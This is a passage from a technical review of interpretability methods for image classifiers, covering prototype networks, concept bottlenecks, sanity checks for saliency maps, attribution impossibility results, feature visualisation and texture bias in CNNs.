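Most of Rudin's own evidence comes from tabular data, in which every column already means something to a person. The loan figures are from Rudin's slides, *What assumptions do we make when using black box predictive models?*

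| Prediction | Opaque model | Interpretable model |
|---|---|---|
| Arrest within two years, Broward County, Florida | COMPAS, with more than 130 factors | Three rules about age, sex and past offences, with similar error rates |
| Default on a loan, about 10,000 applicants | Boosted decision trees, 73% accurate | A sum of ten small scores, 73.8% accurate |

The loan data came from a competition whose organisers had asked for a black box and a separate explanation of it. The COMPAS comparison is weaker evidence than it looks. According to Rudin, COMPAS is opaque because it is secret and would probably be interpretable if its owner published it. The comparison therefore shows that secrecy did not make COMPAS more accurate, but it is little evidence about whether complexity improves accuracy. In a third project, on failures in New York's electrical grid, algorithms differed by at most 1% on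 a fixed dataset. Being able to read the models helped the team find errors in the data, and correcting these improved the predictions significantly.

Rudin also offers a general reason to expect such results, based on Breiman's Rashomon effect. If a dataset allows many different models to be about equally accurate, at least one of them is probably simple enough to understand. Breiman had used the same effect to argue that a simple model's explanation may not be the true one. Both arguments can be right, since a model can be easy to read and accurate without describing how the world works. Rudin presents her argument as a suspicion, not a proof, and it doesn't include a method for finding the simple model.

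None of this applies directly to photographs. A single pixel has no fixed meaning, so a short list of rules about pixels would explain nothing. Rudin accepts that deep learning has major advantages for images and that interpretability is harder to define there. Rudin claims in the 2018 paper that "some forms of interpretability" can go into a vision network without loss of accuracy. The slides contain the broader claim that interpretable vision models can match black boxes. The paper's main evidence was one kind of network, which Rudin had helped to design.

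### ProtoPNet: comparing patches with remembered patches

Birdwatchers often justify an identification by pointing to a part of the bird and saying what it resembles. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, built a network called ProtoPNet that classifies images in a similar way:

1. The convolutional layers of an ordinary CNN turn the photograph into a 7×7 grid. Each position holds a list of numbers, for example 128 of them, describing one patch.
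2. The network stores ten prototypes for each species. A prototype is also a list of 128 numbers, copied from a patch of a training photograph.
3. For each prototype, the network finds the closest of the 49 patches and turns the squared distance $d^2$ into a similarity:

$$\text{similarity} = \log \frac{d^2 + 1}{d^2 + \varepsilon}$$

4. It multiplies each similarity by a weight and adds up the results to get a score for each species.

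The tiny constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.0001 and each list has only two numbers. If a prototype is (0.8, 0.1) and the closest patch is (0.8, 0.2), the squared distance is 0.01 and the similarity is about 4.6. The table continues the example with two prototypes for each of two species. Every prototype has a weight of 1 for its own species and 0 for the other.

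| Prototype | Squared distance to closest patch | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Woodpecker's head | 0.01 | 4.6 |
| Woodpecker's wing | 0.1 | 2.4 |
| Cardinal's head | 1 | 0.7 |
| Cardinal's wing | 0.5 | 1.1 |

The woodpecker scores 7.0 and the cardinal 1.8. A person can see that the head contributed almost twice as much as the wing, and can look at the training photograph each prototype came from. A saliency map would at best have marked the head and the wing.

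Training has three stages. In the first, gradient descent adjusts the convolutional layers and the prototypes together. Extra terms in the loss pull each image towards a prototype of its own species and push it away from those of other species. The second stage replaces each prototype with the nearest patch from a training photograph of the same species, so the network can show a real picture. The third adjusts the final weights, which start at −0.5 between a prototype and any other species. A penalty moves these weights towards zero, so that the network relies less on reasoning of the form "this is a sparrow because it doesn't look like a gull".

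Chen and colleagues compared ProtoPNet with ordinary versions of the same CNNs on CUB, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. They cropped each photograph to the bird.

| Underlying CNN | Ordinary network | ProtoPNet |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 74.6% | 76.1% |
| VGG-19 | 75.1% | 78.0% |
| ResNet-34 | 82.3% | 79.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 81.5% | 78.0% |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.5% | 80.2% |
| DenseNet-161 | 82.2% | 80.1% |

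ProtoPNet was more accurate than the ordinary network with the two older designs and less accurate with the other four, by up to 3.5 points. Adding the scores of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8%, close to the best networks of the time. But three ordinary networks would probably also do better together than one, and the combined model has 30 prototypes per species to look through. A combination of ProtoPNets reached 80.8% on uncropped photographs. The only network in the comparison with no built-in explanation reached 84.1%, and the best of those that only mark the parts they rely on reached 86.5%.

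### Concept bottlenecks: naming the evidence first

ProtoPNet shows a picture that a person has to interpret, whereas a concept bottleneck model produces words. One part of the network predicts concepts that people chose in advance, such as "bone spurs" or "black wings", and a second part predicts the label from those concepts alone.

Suppose the second part grades arthritis by adding the score for joint narrowing to half the score for bone spurs. If the network gives both a score of 2, the grade is 3. Unlike a saliency map, this design lets a radiologist who sees that the supposed spur is a flaw in the image change its score to 0, which lowers the grade to 2.

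Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, tried three ways of training the two parts. Independent training teaches the second part from the true concepts, and sequential training teaches it from the first part's predictions. Joint training adjusts both parts at once to minimise

$$L = L_{\text{label}} + \lambda \, L_{\text{concepts}}$$

A small $\lambda$ allows less accurate concept predictions in exchange for more accurate labels. The tests used ten concepts for grading knee x-rays and 112 for identifying the birds in CUB. Lower numbers are better in both columns.

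| Model | Typical error in knee grade (scale of 0 to 3) | Birds misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9% |

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy in grading knee X-rays, but it reduced accuracy in identifying birds by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. The difference makes sense because radiologists already use the knee model's ten concepts to decide the grade, whereas the bird model's 112 attributes may leave out much of what distinguishes the 200 species.

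Correcting just two concepts reduced the typical error on knees from over 0.4 to about 0.3. The corrections came from the dataset's own labels, so the experiment did not test how well a busy radiologist would do. But when Koh and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.01 for the knees, replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones made the grades slightly worse, because the second part of the model had learned to use the concept scores for something other than the concepts they were named after.

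### When similar patches don't look similar

ProtoPNet compares image patches using lists of numbers from its convolutional layers, which learn only what helps to separate the species. Two patches can therefore have similar numbers but look quite different to a person. Even when both show a head, the match may depend on colour, outline or a stripe above the eye. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) adds a separate method to explain what the prototypes mean. That may help, but it brings back the post-hoc explanation that ProtoPNet was meant to avoid.

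Later designs are meant to fix this during training. PIP-Net trains its prototypes to respond consistently to the same part of an object, and LucidPPN separates colour from shape, although it needs another network to find the parts first. A visible mismatch can also be useful, because people checking PIP-Net on bone x-rays and skin photographs can find a prototype that responds to something irrelevant and set its weight to zero.

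The crop that a person sees may also leave out some of the evidence. *Deep Prototype Learning* (Le, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of medical imaging, warns that the numbers a network computes for a patch can depend on pixels well outside the displayed box. One remedy is to build the prototype network on a BagNet, a CNN whose output at each position depends only on a small patch of the image. But researchers rarely check whether the displayed evidence is what the model used. Of the 101 studies the survey examined in detail, 26 explained predictions with image parts or whole cases, and only four tested whether the explanations were faithful.

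A deeper objection is that only the last step is readable. A woodpecker's score is a sum of terms that each have a meaning, which satisfies Lipton's standard of decomposability. But nobody can explain why the distance to the head prototype was 0.01, because the convolutional layers that produced it are as opaque as those in an ordinary network. *This looks like what?* (2025), a review of these networks, gives the usual defence that the final layer is simple, the decision depends only on the prototypes, and the prototypes come from real data. Rudin likewise describes interpretability as a spectrum and does not claim that such a network is fully transparent. This is a fair reply, but it means that "inherently interpretable" describes much less of a prototype network than of a three-rule model for predicting arrests.

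### What a concept score can hide

Concept scores can contain information beyond the concept they are named for, which researchers call leakage. Suppose a network scores "black wings" at 0.80 for crows and 0.95 for ravens. Both scores indicate black wings, but the part of the network that predicts the species from the scores can use the difference to tell crows from ravens. A person who corrects a crow's score to 1 may accidentally change the answer to raven.

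Rounding the scores to yes or no prevents leakage through the decimals, but not every form of leakage. Koh and colleagues gave all photographs of a species the same concept labels, decided by majority vote. A network could recognise the species first and then look up all 112 concepts, including the leg colour of a bird whose legs are hidden. It would then have perfect concept accuracy without using the concepts to identify the species.

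To test how much the concepts could explain, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, gave classifiers the concepts that people had recorded for each photograph. The best classifier identified only 37.5% of the birds, while concept bottleneck models commonly exceed 70%. The recorded concepts contain errors, and a network may detect finer differences than yes-or-no labels record, so 37.5% is not a strict upper limit. But the gap is too large to attribute to the named concepts without further evidence.

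They then restricted how much of the image each concept score could depend on. With a standard ResNet-50, a simple classifier identified the species from the concept scores 72% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 43% when each score came from a patch of 33×33 pixels, and to 16% with 9×9 pixels. Much of the information had evidently come from outside the part that the concept named. But smaller patches also made the concept scores less accurate, because a wing pattern may not fit inside one.

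Even the local scores often came from the wrong part. The strongest response for a concept about the head was near the head in 80% of cases, but for concepts about the body it was near the correct part in only 18%. The network often used the head instead, since it reveals the species. Training on labels for individual photographs changed these figures to 59% for the head and 46% for the body. Saralajew and colleagues also blurred the relevant part of the bird in a concept embedding model, a variant that passes extra information alongside each concept score. The predicted species changed in 19% of cases, but the scores, which run from 0 to 1, fell by only 0.034 on average, so the concepts alone would have done little to explain the changed predictions.

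The researcher Espinosa Zarlenga defends leakage, arguing that a model with an incomplete list of concepts may need some extra information to be accurate. Saralajew and colleagues agree, but want developers to find out where the information comes from before crediting the concepts. That seems right, particularly if people will correct the scores.

Concept labels also take a lot of work to collect. CUB records 312 attributes for each photograph, about 3.7 million judgements in all, even with only one annotator per photograph. Koh and colleagues argue that good concepts can reduce the number of training images needed. On knee X-rays, a sequential bottleneck trained on a quarter of the data did about as well as an ordinary network trained on all of it, but they found no such saving on bird photographs. ProtoPNet avoids this work because it needs only the species label, though a version for mammograms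 requires people to mark healthy areas in training images.

### Whether an accuracy gap remains

The newest interpretable designs have largely closed the accuracy gap with ordinary CNNs on photographs of closely related categories. *OPAL* (Carretero, Angulo and colleagues, 2026) compared nine interpretable designs with an ordinary ConvNeXt-Tiny, a modern CNN. The table shows the accuracy of three of these designs.

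| Photographs | Ordinary network | ProtoPNet | PIP-Net | OPAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 84.2% | 79.2% | 84.3% | 85.6% |
| Cars | 87.8% | 86.1% | 88.2% | 90.3% |
| Pets | 91.0% | 80.9% | 92.0% | 92.8% |
| Dogs | 85.3% | 77.4% | 80.8% | 86.9% |
| Flowers | 95.6% | 92.1% | 91.8% | 96.1% |

ProtoPNet is further behind this network than it was behind the CNNs of 2018, by as much as 10 points on pets. OPAL is ahead on all five datasets. Across nine underlying CNNs and the same five datasets, OPAL matched or beat the ordinary version in 39 of 45 comparisons and never trailed by more than one point. But some of the largest gains may reflect weak baselines. OPAL added 12 points to a ResNet-50 on cars, where the ordinary ResNet-50 had reached only 72% under the shared training schedule.

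OPAL also gives up ProtoPNet's comparison with patches from training photographs. Its prototypes are fixed directions that the designers assign to each class before training. Users can see where each prototype responded and find other images in which it responded to a similar part. But the network doesn't use stored patches in its calculation, so "this looks like that" no longer literally describes how it classifies an image.

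*Part-Set Prototypes for Explainable Mountain Gazelles Sex Classification* (2026) reports a smaller gap. Its prototype model scored 0.878 on a measure that averages performance over males and females, against 0.891 for an opaque classifier using the same fixed image features. For concept bottlenecks, the gap depends on what counts as interpretable. On bird images, they come close to ordinary networks when their concept scores may contain leaked information, but fall far behind when each score must come from a small patch of the image.

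The knee x-ray comparison was fair and found that interpretability did not reduce accuracy, but it covered only one task, with an unusually suitable set of concepts. Le and colleagues included 486 medical prototype studies in their review and could not determine whether the same is true more generally. A new model usually differs from the models it is compared with in its underlying network and training data as well as its prototypes, so nobody can tell which change affected the accuracy. Le and colleagues recommend comparing each model with the same network without the prototype layer. Some teams combine a prototype network with an ordinary classifier. This may raise accuracy, but if switching off the prototypes leaves the answer unchanged, the prototypes do not explain that answer.

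### Why practitioners do or don't adopt these designs

Researchers' interest is clear from the survey, which counted 42 medical studies using prototypes from 2023, 79 from 2024 and 129 from 2025. Many of these studies use prototypes for reasons other than interpretability, such as learning from a few labelled scans, and the counts don't measure how many hospitals use the models. Some teams have involved clinicians. One did so when testing a model that estimates the age of a fetus from ultrasound. On average, the four prototypes this model displays account for about 80% of its calculation.

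Interpretable networks are harder to build, which is probably one obstacle to their use. An engineer can add Grad-CAM to a finished network without retraining it, whereas ProtoPNet requires three stages of training and several loss terms that have to be balanced. Carretero and colleagues, who designed OPAL to train in one stage with an ordinary loss, note that developers have to adjust ProtoPNet's balance for each dataset. Rudin adds that many organisations lack people with the right training, and that common software offers little support for interpretable models. But she argues that when the decision is serious, a flawed model is worse than the extra work.

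Rudin also blames the profit motive, since a company can charge for each prediction from a secret model but would struggle to sell three rules that anyone can copy. This explanation fits COMPAS better than prototype networks, which can be as large and proprietary as other CNNs. All these explanations come from people who build interpretable models, not from surveys of those who decided against them. Rudin has proposed requiring organisations that introduce a black-box model to report how accurately interpretable methods perform the same task. For medical images, these reports would also provide many of the comparisons that researchers have not made.

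## Do the visualisations show what the network computed?

Rudin's photograph of a dog, with almost identical maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute", is a single example, but photographs whose maps look sensible would be weak evidence in defence of saliency maps. If a map outlines a bird, people readily believe that the network used the bird, yet a program that only traces outlines would draw a similar picture without any network. Researchers can't tell by eye whether a map is faithful, so they have to test it another way.

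### Randomising the weights and the labels

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two such tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. Each test destroys something that a faithful map should depend on and checks whether the map changes.

The first test replaces a network's trained weights with random numbers, one layer at a time, from the layer that produces the class scores back to the layer nearest the input. After each step, the researchers make a new map of the same image and compare it with the original map. For Inception v3, a CNN trained on ImageNet, this took 17 steps. After the last step, the network retains nothing it learned, so a map that still looks the same cannot be showing what the network learned. The researchers also randomised each layer separately, leaving the others intact, and got similar results.

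In the second test, researchers shuffle the labels of the training images and train a new network until it predicts more than 95% of the shuffled labels correctly. It can do this only by memorising them, and it does no better than chance on new images. The researchers then compare its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. If the map of a CT scan stayed the same when the network had been trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, it could not explain how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

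Adebayo and colleagues measured the similarity between maps in four ways. Two used Spearman's rank correlation, which compares how two maps rank the pixels. They calculated it once with the signs that mark evidence for and against a class, and once without them. The third measure compared local structure, and the fourth compared edge directions.

Gradient maps and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed, and their pictures stayed the same even when every weight in the network was random. Guided Grad-CAM failed because all its fine detail comes from guided backpropagation. The stripes in Guided Grad-CAM's picture of a tiger cat are therefore no evidence that the network used stripes.

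The visualisations that failed closely resembled the output of an edge detector, which needs neither a network nor training data. The design of CNNs partly explains this. In a network with one convolutional layer, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby responses pass through the ReLU. Across a uniform area the same responses pass everywhere, so the gradient is constant, but at an edge different ones pass. Edges can therefore appear in a map even if the network has learned nothing.

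### Maps that keep the outline but lose the signs

Integrated gradients, a popular method, gave a mixed result. The method starts from a baseline, usually a black image, and brightens it step by step into the photograph. It averages the gradient over these steps, then multiplies the average at each pixel by the difference between the photograph and the baseline. After Adebayo and colleagues randomised several blocks of layers, the bird was still visible in the maps, but the evidence for and against the class was scrambled.

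An invented example with eight pixels shows how this happens. Four are part of a black background, and the other four are part of a white digit with a brightness of 1. The gradients in the second row are random.

| | Background (four pixels) | Digit, pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map from trained weights | 0 | 3 | −2 | 1 | −4 |
| Map from random weights | 0 | 1 | 3 | −4 | −2 |

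The background is zero in both maps, whatever the gradient, because its brightness is zero. The rank correlation between the two maps is exactly 0 with the signs and 0.76 without them, and a person looking at the maps without signs would see the same digit twice.

Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, confirmed the cause by leaving out the multiplication. The maps then looked random from the third randomised layer onwards. In a network that classifies text, integrated gradients responded to randomisation with or without the multiplication. They recommend comparing both versions of a map, which would at least show how much of the picture comes from the photograph.

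### How guided backpropagation recovers the photograph

Nie, Zhang and Patel explained the other failures in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*. They proved that in a simple CNN with enough random filters, guided backpropagation approximately reproduces the input image, whichever class score it starts from.

Suppose a patch has two pixels, with values of −1 and 1 relative to mid-grey, and the network has four filters.

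| Filter | Response to the patch | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | −1 | 0 |
| (−1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| (0, −1) | −1 | 0 |

Only the second and third filters are active, and their sum is (−1, 1), which is the patch. Neither filter looks like the patch, but each is active because it partly matches the patch. Guided backpropagation adds up active filters using only positive signals from above. With many random filters, the parts that don't match the patch cancel out. The plain gradient also uses negative signals, so if the signals are 1 and −1, the sum is (−1, −1) and the edge disappears. Over many filters this produces noise, which is the correct picture of a network with random weights.

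The deconvnet recovers the image only if the network has max pooling, because the positions of the largest values carry information about the image. This explains why Springenberg and colleagues had trouble with a network that lacked pooling. Small filters also matter. A fully connected network with 70,000 hidden units produced a worse image than a CNN with 64 filters.

Nie and colleagues also tested a trained VGG-16. They altered a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that the network labelled it "busby", a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed a great deal, while the pictures from guided backpropagation and the deconvnet hardly changed. However, the trained network's pictures left out parts of the background that appeared in pictures from a network with random weights. Guided backpropagation therefore shows which details the trained weights let through the convolutional layers, but not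 why the network assigned the image to one class rather than another.

### Whether the test was fair

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the result of the sanity check depends on the task. A faithful map of a handwritten digit should highlight the digit, since there is nothing else in the image, and a map from a random network may highlight it for the same reason. The two maps would then look alike even if the method were faithful. Many ImageNet photographs also have a single object in the middle, so the same problem may arise there.

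One way to test these visualisations is to train a network on a task where it should ignore part of the image. In one such task, each image paired an object from one group of classes, such as an espresso, with an object from another, such as a baboon, and only the first determined the label. A random network's maps highlighted both objects. After training, guided backpropagation and plain gradient maps highlighted only the espresso. In another task, each image showed a digit beside a shape. One network learned to name the digit and another the shape, and both methods highlighted the right object for each network.

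So guided backpropagation can depend on the network, and the original failures were partly due to the images. This is still compatible with the theory of image recovery, because a network trained to ignore baboons can filter them out in its convolutional layers, and guided backpropagation might then show the espresso whichever class score it started from. Yona and Greenfeld compared different networks, whereas Nie and colleagues compared different classes in the same network. The comparison between classes is more relevant to why a network preferred one label to another.

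Yona and Greenfeld also worried that the test is too easy to pass. A method that turned the weights into meaningless noise would pass it, because different weights would produce different noise. Researchers still sometimes conclude too much from a pass. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the test to maps from a new kind of transformer, found that they changed, and took this to suggest that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees". The change shows that the maps depend on the weights, but not that they highlight what the model sees.

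### What attribution methods cannot guarantee

A method can depend on the network and still mislead people about what would happen if the image were different. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved this for integrated gradients and SHAP, a method based on Shapley values. Both are complete, meaning that the pixels' contributions add up to the difference between the image's score and the baseline's. Both are also linear, meaning that if a model only adds up a separate function of each input, each input's contribution depends only on its own function.

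The next table shows three invented networks whose score depends on one pixel. The pixel's brightness is 0.5 in the photograph and 0 in the baseline.

| Network | Score at 0 | Score at 0.4 | Score at 0.5 | Score at 0.6 | Contribution of the pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.8 | 1 | 1.2 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Brightening the pixel slightly raises the score in network A, lowers it in B and does nothing in C, but the pixel's contribution is 1 in all three. Bilodeau and colleagues showed that such networks exist for any contribution and any behaviour near the photograph, as long as the networks are reasonably flexible, as ordinary ReLU networks are. Without knowing more about the network, nobody can be sure of doing better than chance at predicting which way the score would move. The plain gradient does not have this problem for small enough changes.

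The theorem rules out a guarantee but leaves open that some maps are accurate, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments in which they changed single inputs by up to a tenth of their range. On simple tables of data, the gradient and two other local methods could outperform SHAP and integrated gradients. On images, all five did about as well as guessing. This was a harsh test for images, since one pixel rarely matters much and people read maps by region. Bilodeau and colleagues advise deciding exactly what one wants to know, then changing the input and rerunning the network as many times as necessary. Occlusion already does this for whole regions.

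*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when the features are strongly correlated. Because of Breiman's Rashomon effect, if two features carry nearly the same information, one accurate model may rely mostly on the first and an equally accurate one on the second. A single ranking cannot be faithful to both models. Neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, so maps may well change when a hospital retrains its network, even if accuracy stays the same. This matters less to someone asking about one fixed network.

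### Can people predict what a unit will respond to?

Researchers have tested whether feature visualisations help people predict a network's behaviour. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) showed people two photographs and asked which activated a particular feature map in InceptionV1 more strongly. As a guide, participants saw either images synthesised by the method of Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert or other photographs that had produced the map's strongest and weakest responses.

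| Guide | Correct answers | Correct with a single guide image |
|---|---|---|
| Synthesised images | 82% | 65% |
| Photographs | 92% | 73% |

The synthesised images clearly helped, since people without reference images scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. Photographs, which the researchers had included only as a baseline, helped more, and people answered almost four seconds faster with them. Experts did no better than beginners, and feature maps chosen for being easy to interpret were not significantly easier than randomly chosen ones.

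However, predicting a feature map's responses isn't quite the same as understanding what it detects. A participant who mistakes a detector of circles for a detector of clocks will usually still choose correctly, and this experiment did not measure whether synthesised images help people tell the two apart. The experiment was also deliberately easy, because participants chose between photographs from the extremes of the feature map's responses.

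Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the task with nine networks, 767 units and more than 1,900 people. The networks ranged from 6.8 million to 89 million weights, and some were trained on 400 million images instead of about one million. None was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet (InceptionV1), the smallest and oldest, and the newest designs were slightly harder. The researchers had reason to hope that larger networks would be easier, because a network with more units doesn't have to pack as many features into each. With photographs as a guide, people were right about 80% of the time for every network.

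For two of the networks, the researchers then made the task a little harder by choosing photographs from around the 99th percentile of a unit's responses instead of the very top. Accuracy fell almost to chance with synthesised images and also dropped sharply with photographs. This is a serious limitation because most of a unit's responses are much weaker than those at the 99th percentile, as Cammarata had found with a curve detector.

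### Synthesised images and ordinary photographs

Activation maximisation looks only for a unit's strongest response, which reveals little about how the unit responds to other images. Two units might both respond most strongly to the same drawing of a curve, while one responds strongly to circles and the other hardly at all. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) proved in *Don't trust your eyes* that, for neural networks in general, the images with the highest and lowest responses cannot guarantee even a rough prediction, such as whether the response to a new photograph will be closer to the maximum or the minimum.

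Researchers have shown that a person with access to a network can alter it so that its feature visualisations show unrelated patterns, while its accuracy on photographs stays almost or exactly the same. An inspector who receives a network from its developer therefore can't rely on these pictures to learn what the network does.

Geirhos and colleagues also tested an unaltered InceptionV1, since most developers do not intend to deceive anyone. They synthesised an image for each class and compared each layer's responses to that image with its responses to photographs of the class. They scaled similarity so that two photographs of the same class score 1 and photographs of different classes score 0. The score for synthesised images was close to 0 through the first two-thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. In the earlier layers, the network's responses to a synthesised cat were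 about as different from its responses to photographs of cats as from its responses to photographs of pizza.

They concluded that feature visualisation does not explain how networks process natural images. That is too broad for a unit like the curve detector, which researchers also tested with photographs, drawings and a handmade copy of the unit. The check also covered only images synthesised for whole classes. Their practical advice is more moderate. They recommend combining the pictures with photographs and using them to explore a network, not to confirm a conclusion about it.

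*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) makes synthesised images more like photographs. It searches for an image whose responses in several layers have a similar distribution to those of real photographs, rather than one that maximises a response. For units inside the network, it also gives more weight to the responses that contributed to the chosen unit. This discourages images that repeat one motif over and over. Such repetition excites a unit strongly but is rare in photographs.

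In *VITAL*, 58 people rated how well a picture matched a class name, rated how well a picture of an inner unit matched photographs that excite it, and described a picture in their own words. The paper's method did best on all three tasks. A computer scored how similar each description was to the true class, and the median score was more than 0.2 higher than for the other methods.

The pictures are evidently easier to recognise, but they may not be more faithful. The method builds a picture for "zebra" that produces activity inside the network similar to that produced by photographs of zebras, so some of the recognisable detail may come from the photographs without being needed to activate the unit. The three tasks measured resemblance and recognition. Asking people to predict a unit's moderate responses, as Zimmermann and colleagues did, would better test whether the new pictures improve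 understanding.

### Checking the label on a unit

Automatic methods attach a word to a unit, and a score measures how well the word fits. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) tested these scores. Many common scores stayed the same after massive changes to the labels marking which images contain a concept, so they could hardly distinguish a good explanation from a bad one.

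This can easily happen with a rare concept. Suppose a unit is active on 500 of 10,000 images, including nine of the ten that show zebras, and someone proposes that it detects zebras.

| Score | With the true zebra labels | After deleting every zebra label |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (share of images where unit and label agree) | 95.1% | 95.0% |
| Intersection over union | 1.8% | 0% |

An accuracy of 95% is little evidence that the unit detects zebras, because it would score almost the same if none of the images contained one. The unit scores poorly on intersection over union, the measure used in Network Dissection, because 491 of the 500 images that excite it contain no zebra.

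The score also depends on which images the researchers happened to use. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, calculated how far it could be from its true value. If they choose among $K$ concepts using $n$ images, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the error in accuracy is no more than

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2K/\delta)}{2n}}$$

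With 1,000 concepts, 10,000 images and 95% confidence, the margin is about 2.3 percentage points. For intersection over union, only images that contain the concept or excite the unit count towards $n$. The zebra example has 501 such images, so the margin grows to about 10 points. A fine-grained label may therefore need far more images than a common one.

Yan and colleagues also choose the label repeatedly, each time using a different random sample of the images. If the answer varies between "zebra" and "stripes", their method reports a set of candidates instead of a single word, with a stated probability that the set includes the right one. This shows how uncertain the label is, but it cannot show which of the two causes the response if stripes and zebras nearly always appear together in the images.

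### Which question each method can answer

The experiments and proofs support using most of these methods for a narrower question than the one people usually ask.

| Method | What it can show | What it cannot show by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | How a tiny change to a pixel would affect the class score | What would happen if an object disappeared |
| Occlusion | How the score changes when a particular filler covers a region | Which property of the region mattered |
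| Grad-CAM | Roughly where the last convolutional layer had evidence for a class | What that evidence consisted of |
| Guided backpropagation and deconvnet | Which details of the image get through the convolutional layers | Why the network chose one class over another |
| Integrated gradients and SHAP | One way of dividing the difference from a baseline score among the pixels | Whether changing a pixel would raise or lower the score |
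| Synthesised images | Something that excites a unit very strongly | How the unit responds to most photographs |
| Photographs with the strongest responses | What tends to be present when a unit responds strongly | Which of the things present causes the response |
| Concept labels | How closely a unit's responses match a concept in a given set of images | Whether the network uses the unit to recognise that concept |

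Occlusion comes closest to showing a radiologist whether a diagnosis depended on a shadow in a scan, but it covers the shadow with a grey square, which is unlike anything in the training scans. Replacing the shadow with what looks like healthy tissue would be more useful, if someone can do so without adding or removing other signs of disease.

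## Texture, shape and imperceptible patterns: which features the networks use

The deconvnet pictures of Zeiler and Fergus seemed to show a network building up objects from parts, and many researchers concluded that CNNs recognise objects mainly by shape. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, called this the shape hypothesis. As evidence against it, they noted that CNNs could still classify images with their overall shape scrambled, as long as the texture remained, and were bad at recognising sketches.

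The deconvnet pictures can't separate shape from texture. Both are cues, meaning properties of the pictured object that a network may use. Researchers can find out which cue matters without looking inside the network, by changing one cue, leaving the other alone and recording the network's output.

### A cat with an elephant's skin

Geirhos and colleagues used style transfer, which repaints one image with the surface patterns of another, to give a photograph of a cat the texture of elephant skin. ResNet-50 gave the original photograph a 71% probability of being a tabby cat. It gave the repainted one a 64% probability of being an Indian elephant, and none of its top three guesses was a cat.

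The 1,280 test images, in 16 categories, combined 160 photographs of objects with 48 textures. All four CNNs had classified every original object and texture correctly, so a network that answered "elephant" for a cat with an elephant's texture could recognise the cat in the original photograph. Ninety-seven people took part across the series of experiments. They saw each image for 300 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern, and then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The instructions favoured neither shape nor texture.

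The table includes only answers that matched either the shape or the texture. Shape bias is the share of these answers that matched the shape.

| | Chose the shape | Chose the texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet (the 2012 network) | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

One possible reason is that ImageNet doesn't require a network to learn shapes. The BagNets tested here, versions of ResNet-50 limited to small patches of each image, do surprisingly well on it. For a harder test, Geirhos and colleagues re-rendered every ImageNet image in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer helped to predict the label. The table shows top-5 accuracy for networks trained and tested on the same kind of image.

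| Network | Ordinary ImageNet | Stylised ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.9% | 79.0% |
| BagNet, 33×33 pixels | 86.4% | 48.9% |
| BagNet, 17×17 pixels | 80.3% | 29.3% |
| BagNet, 9×9 pixels | 70.0% | 10.0% |

A patch of 9×9 pixels is usually too small to contain a whole ear, so the 70% score must come mostly from very local evidence. Such evidence is therefore enough for a respectable score, but an ordinary ResNet-50 may not work the same way.

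Training on the stylised images raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 81%. The network also reached 82.6% accuracy on ordinary photographs without having trained on any, whereas a network trained on ordinary photographs reached 16.4% on stylised ones. It was also more accurate under almost every distortion the researchers tried, except blurring. A network trained on both kinds of image and then fine-tuned on ordinary photographs had a top-1 accuracy of 76.7%, slightly above the usual 76.1%.

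### Shape information that the answers did not reveal

If the same network can learn either cue, the preference for texture probably comes from training. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested this with large letters, each made up of small copies of a different letter. CNNs learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones.

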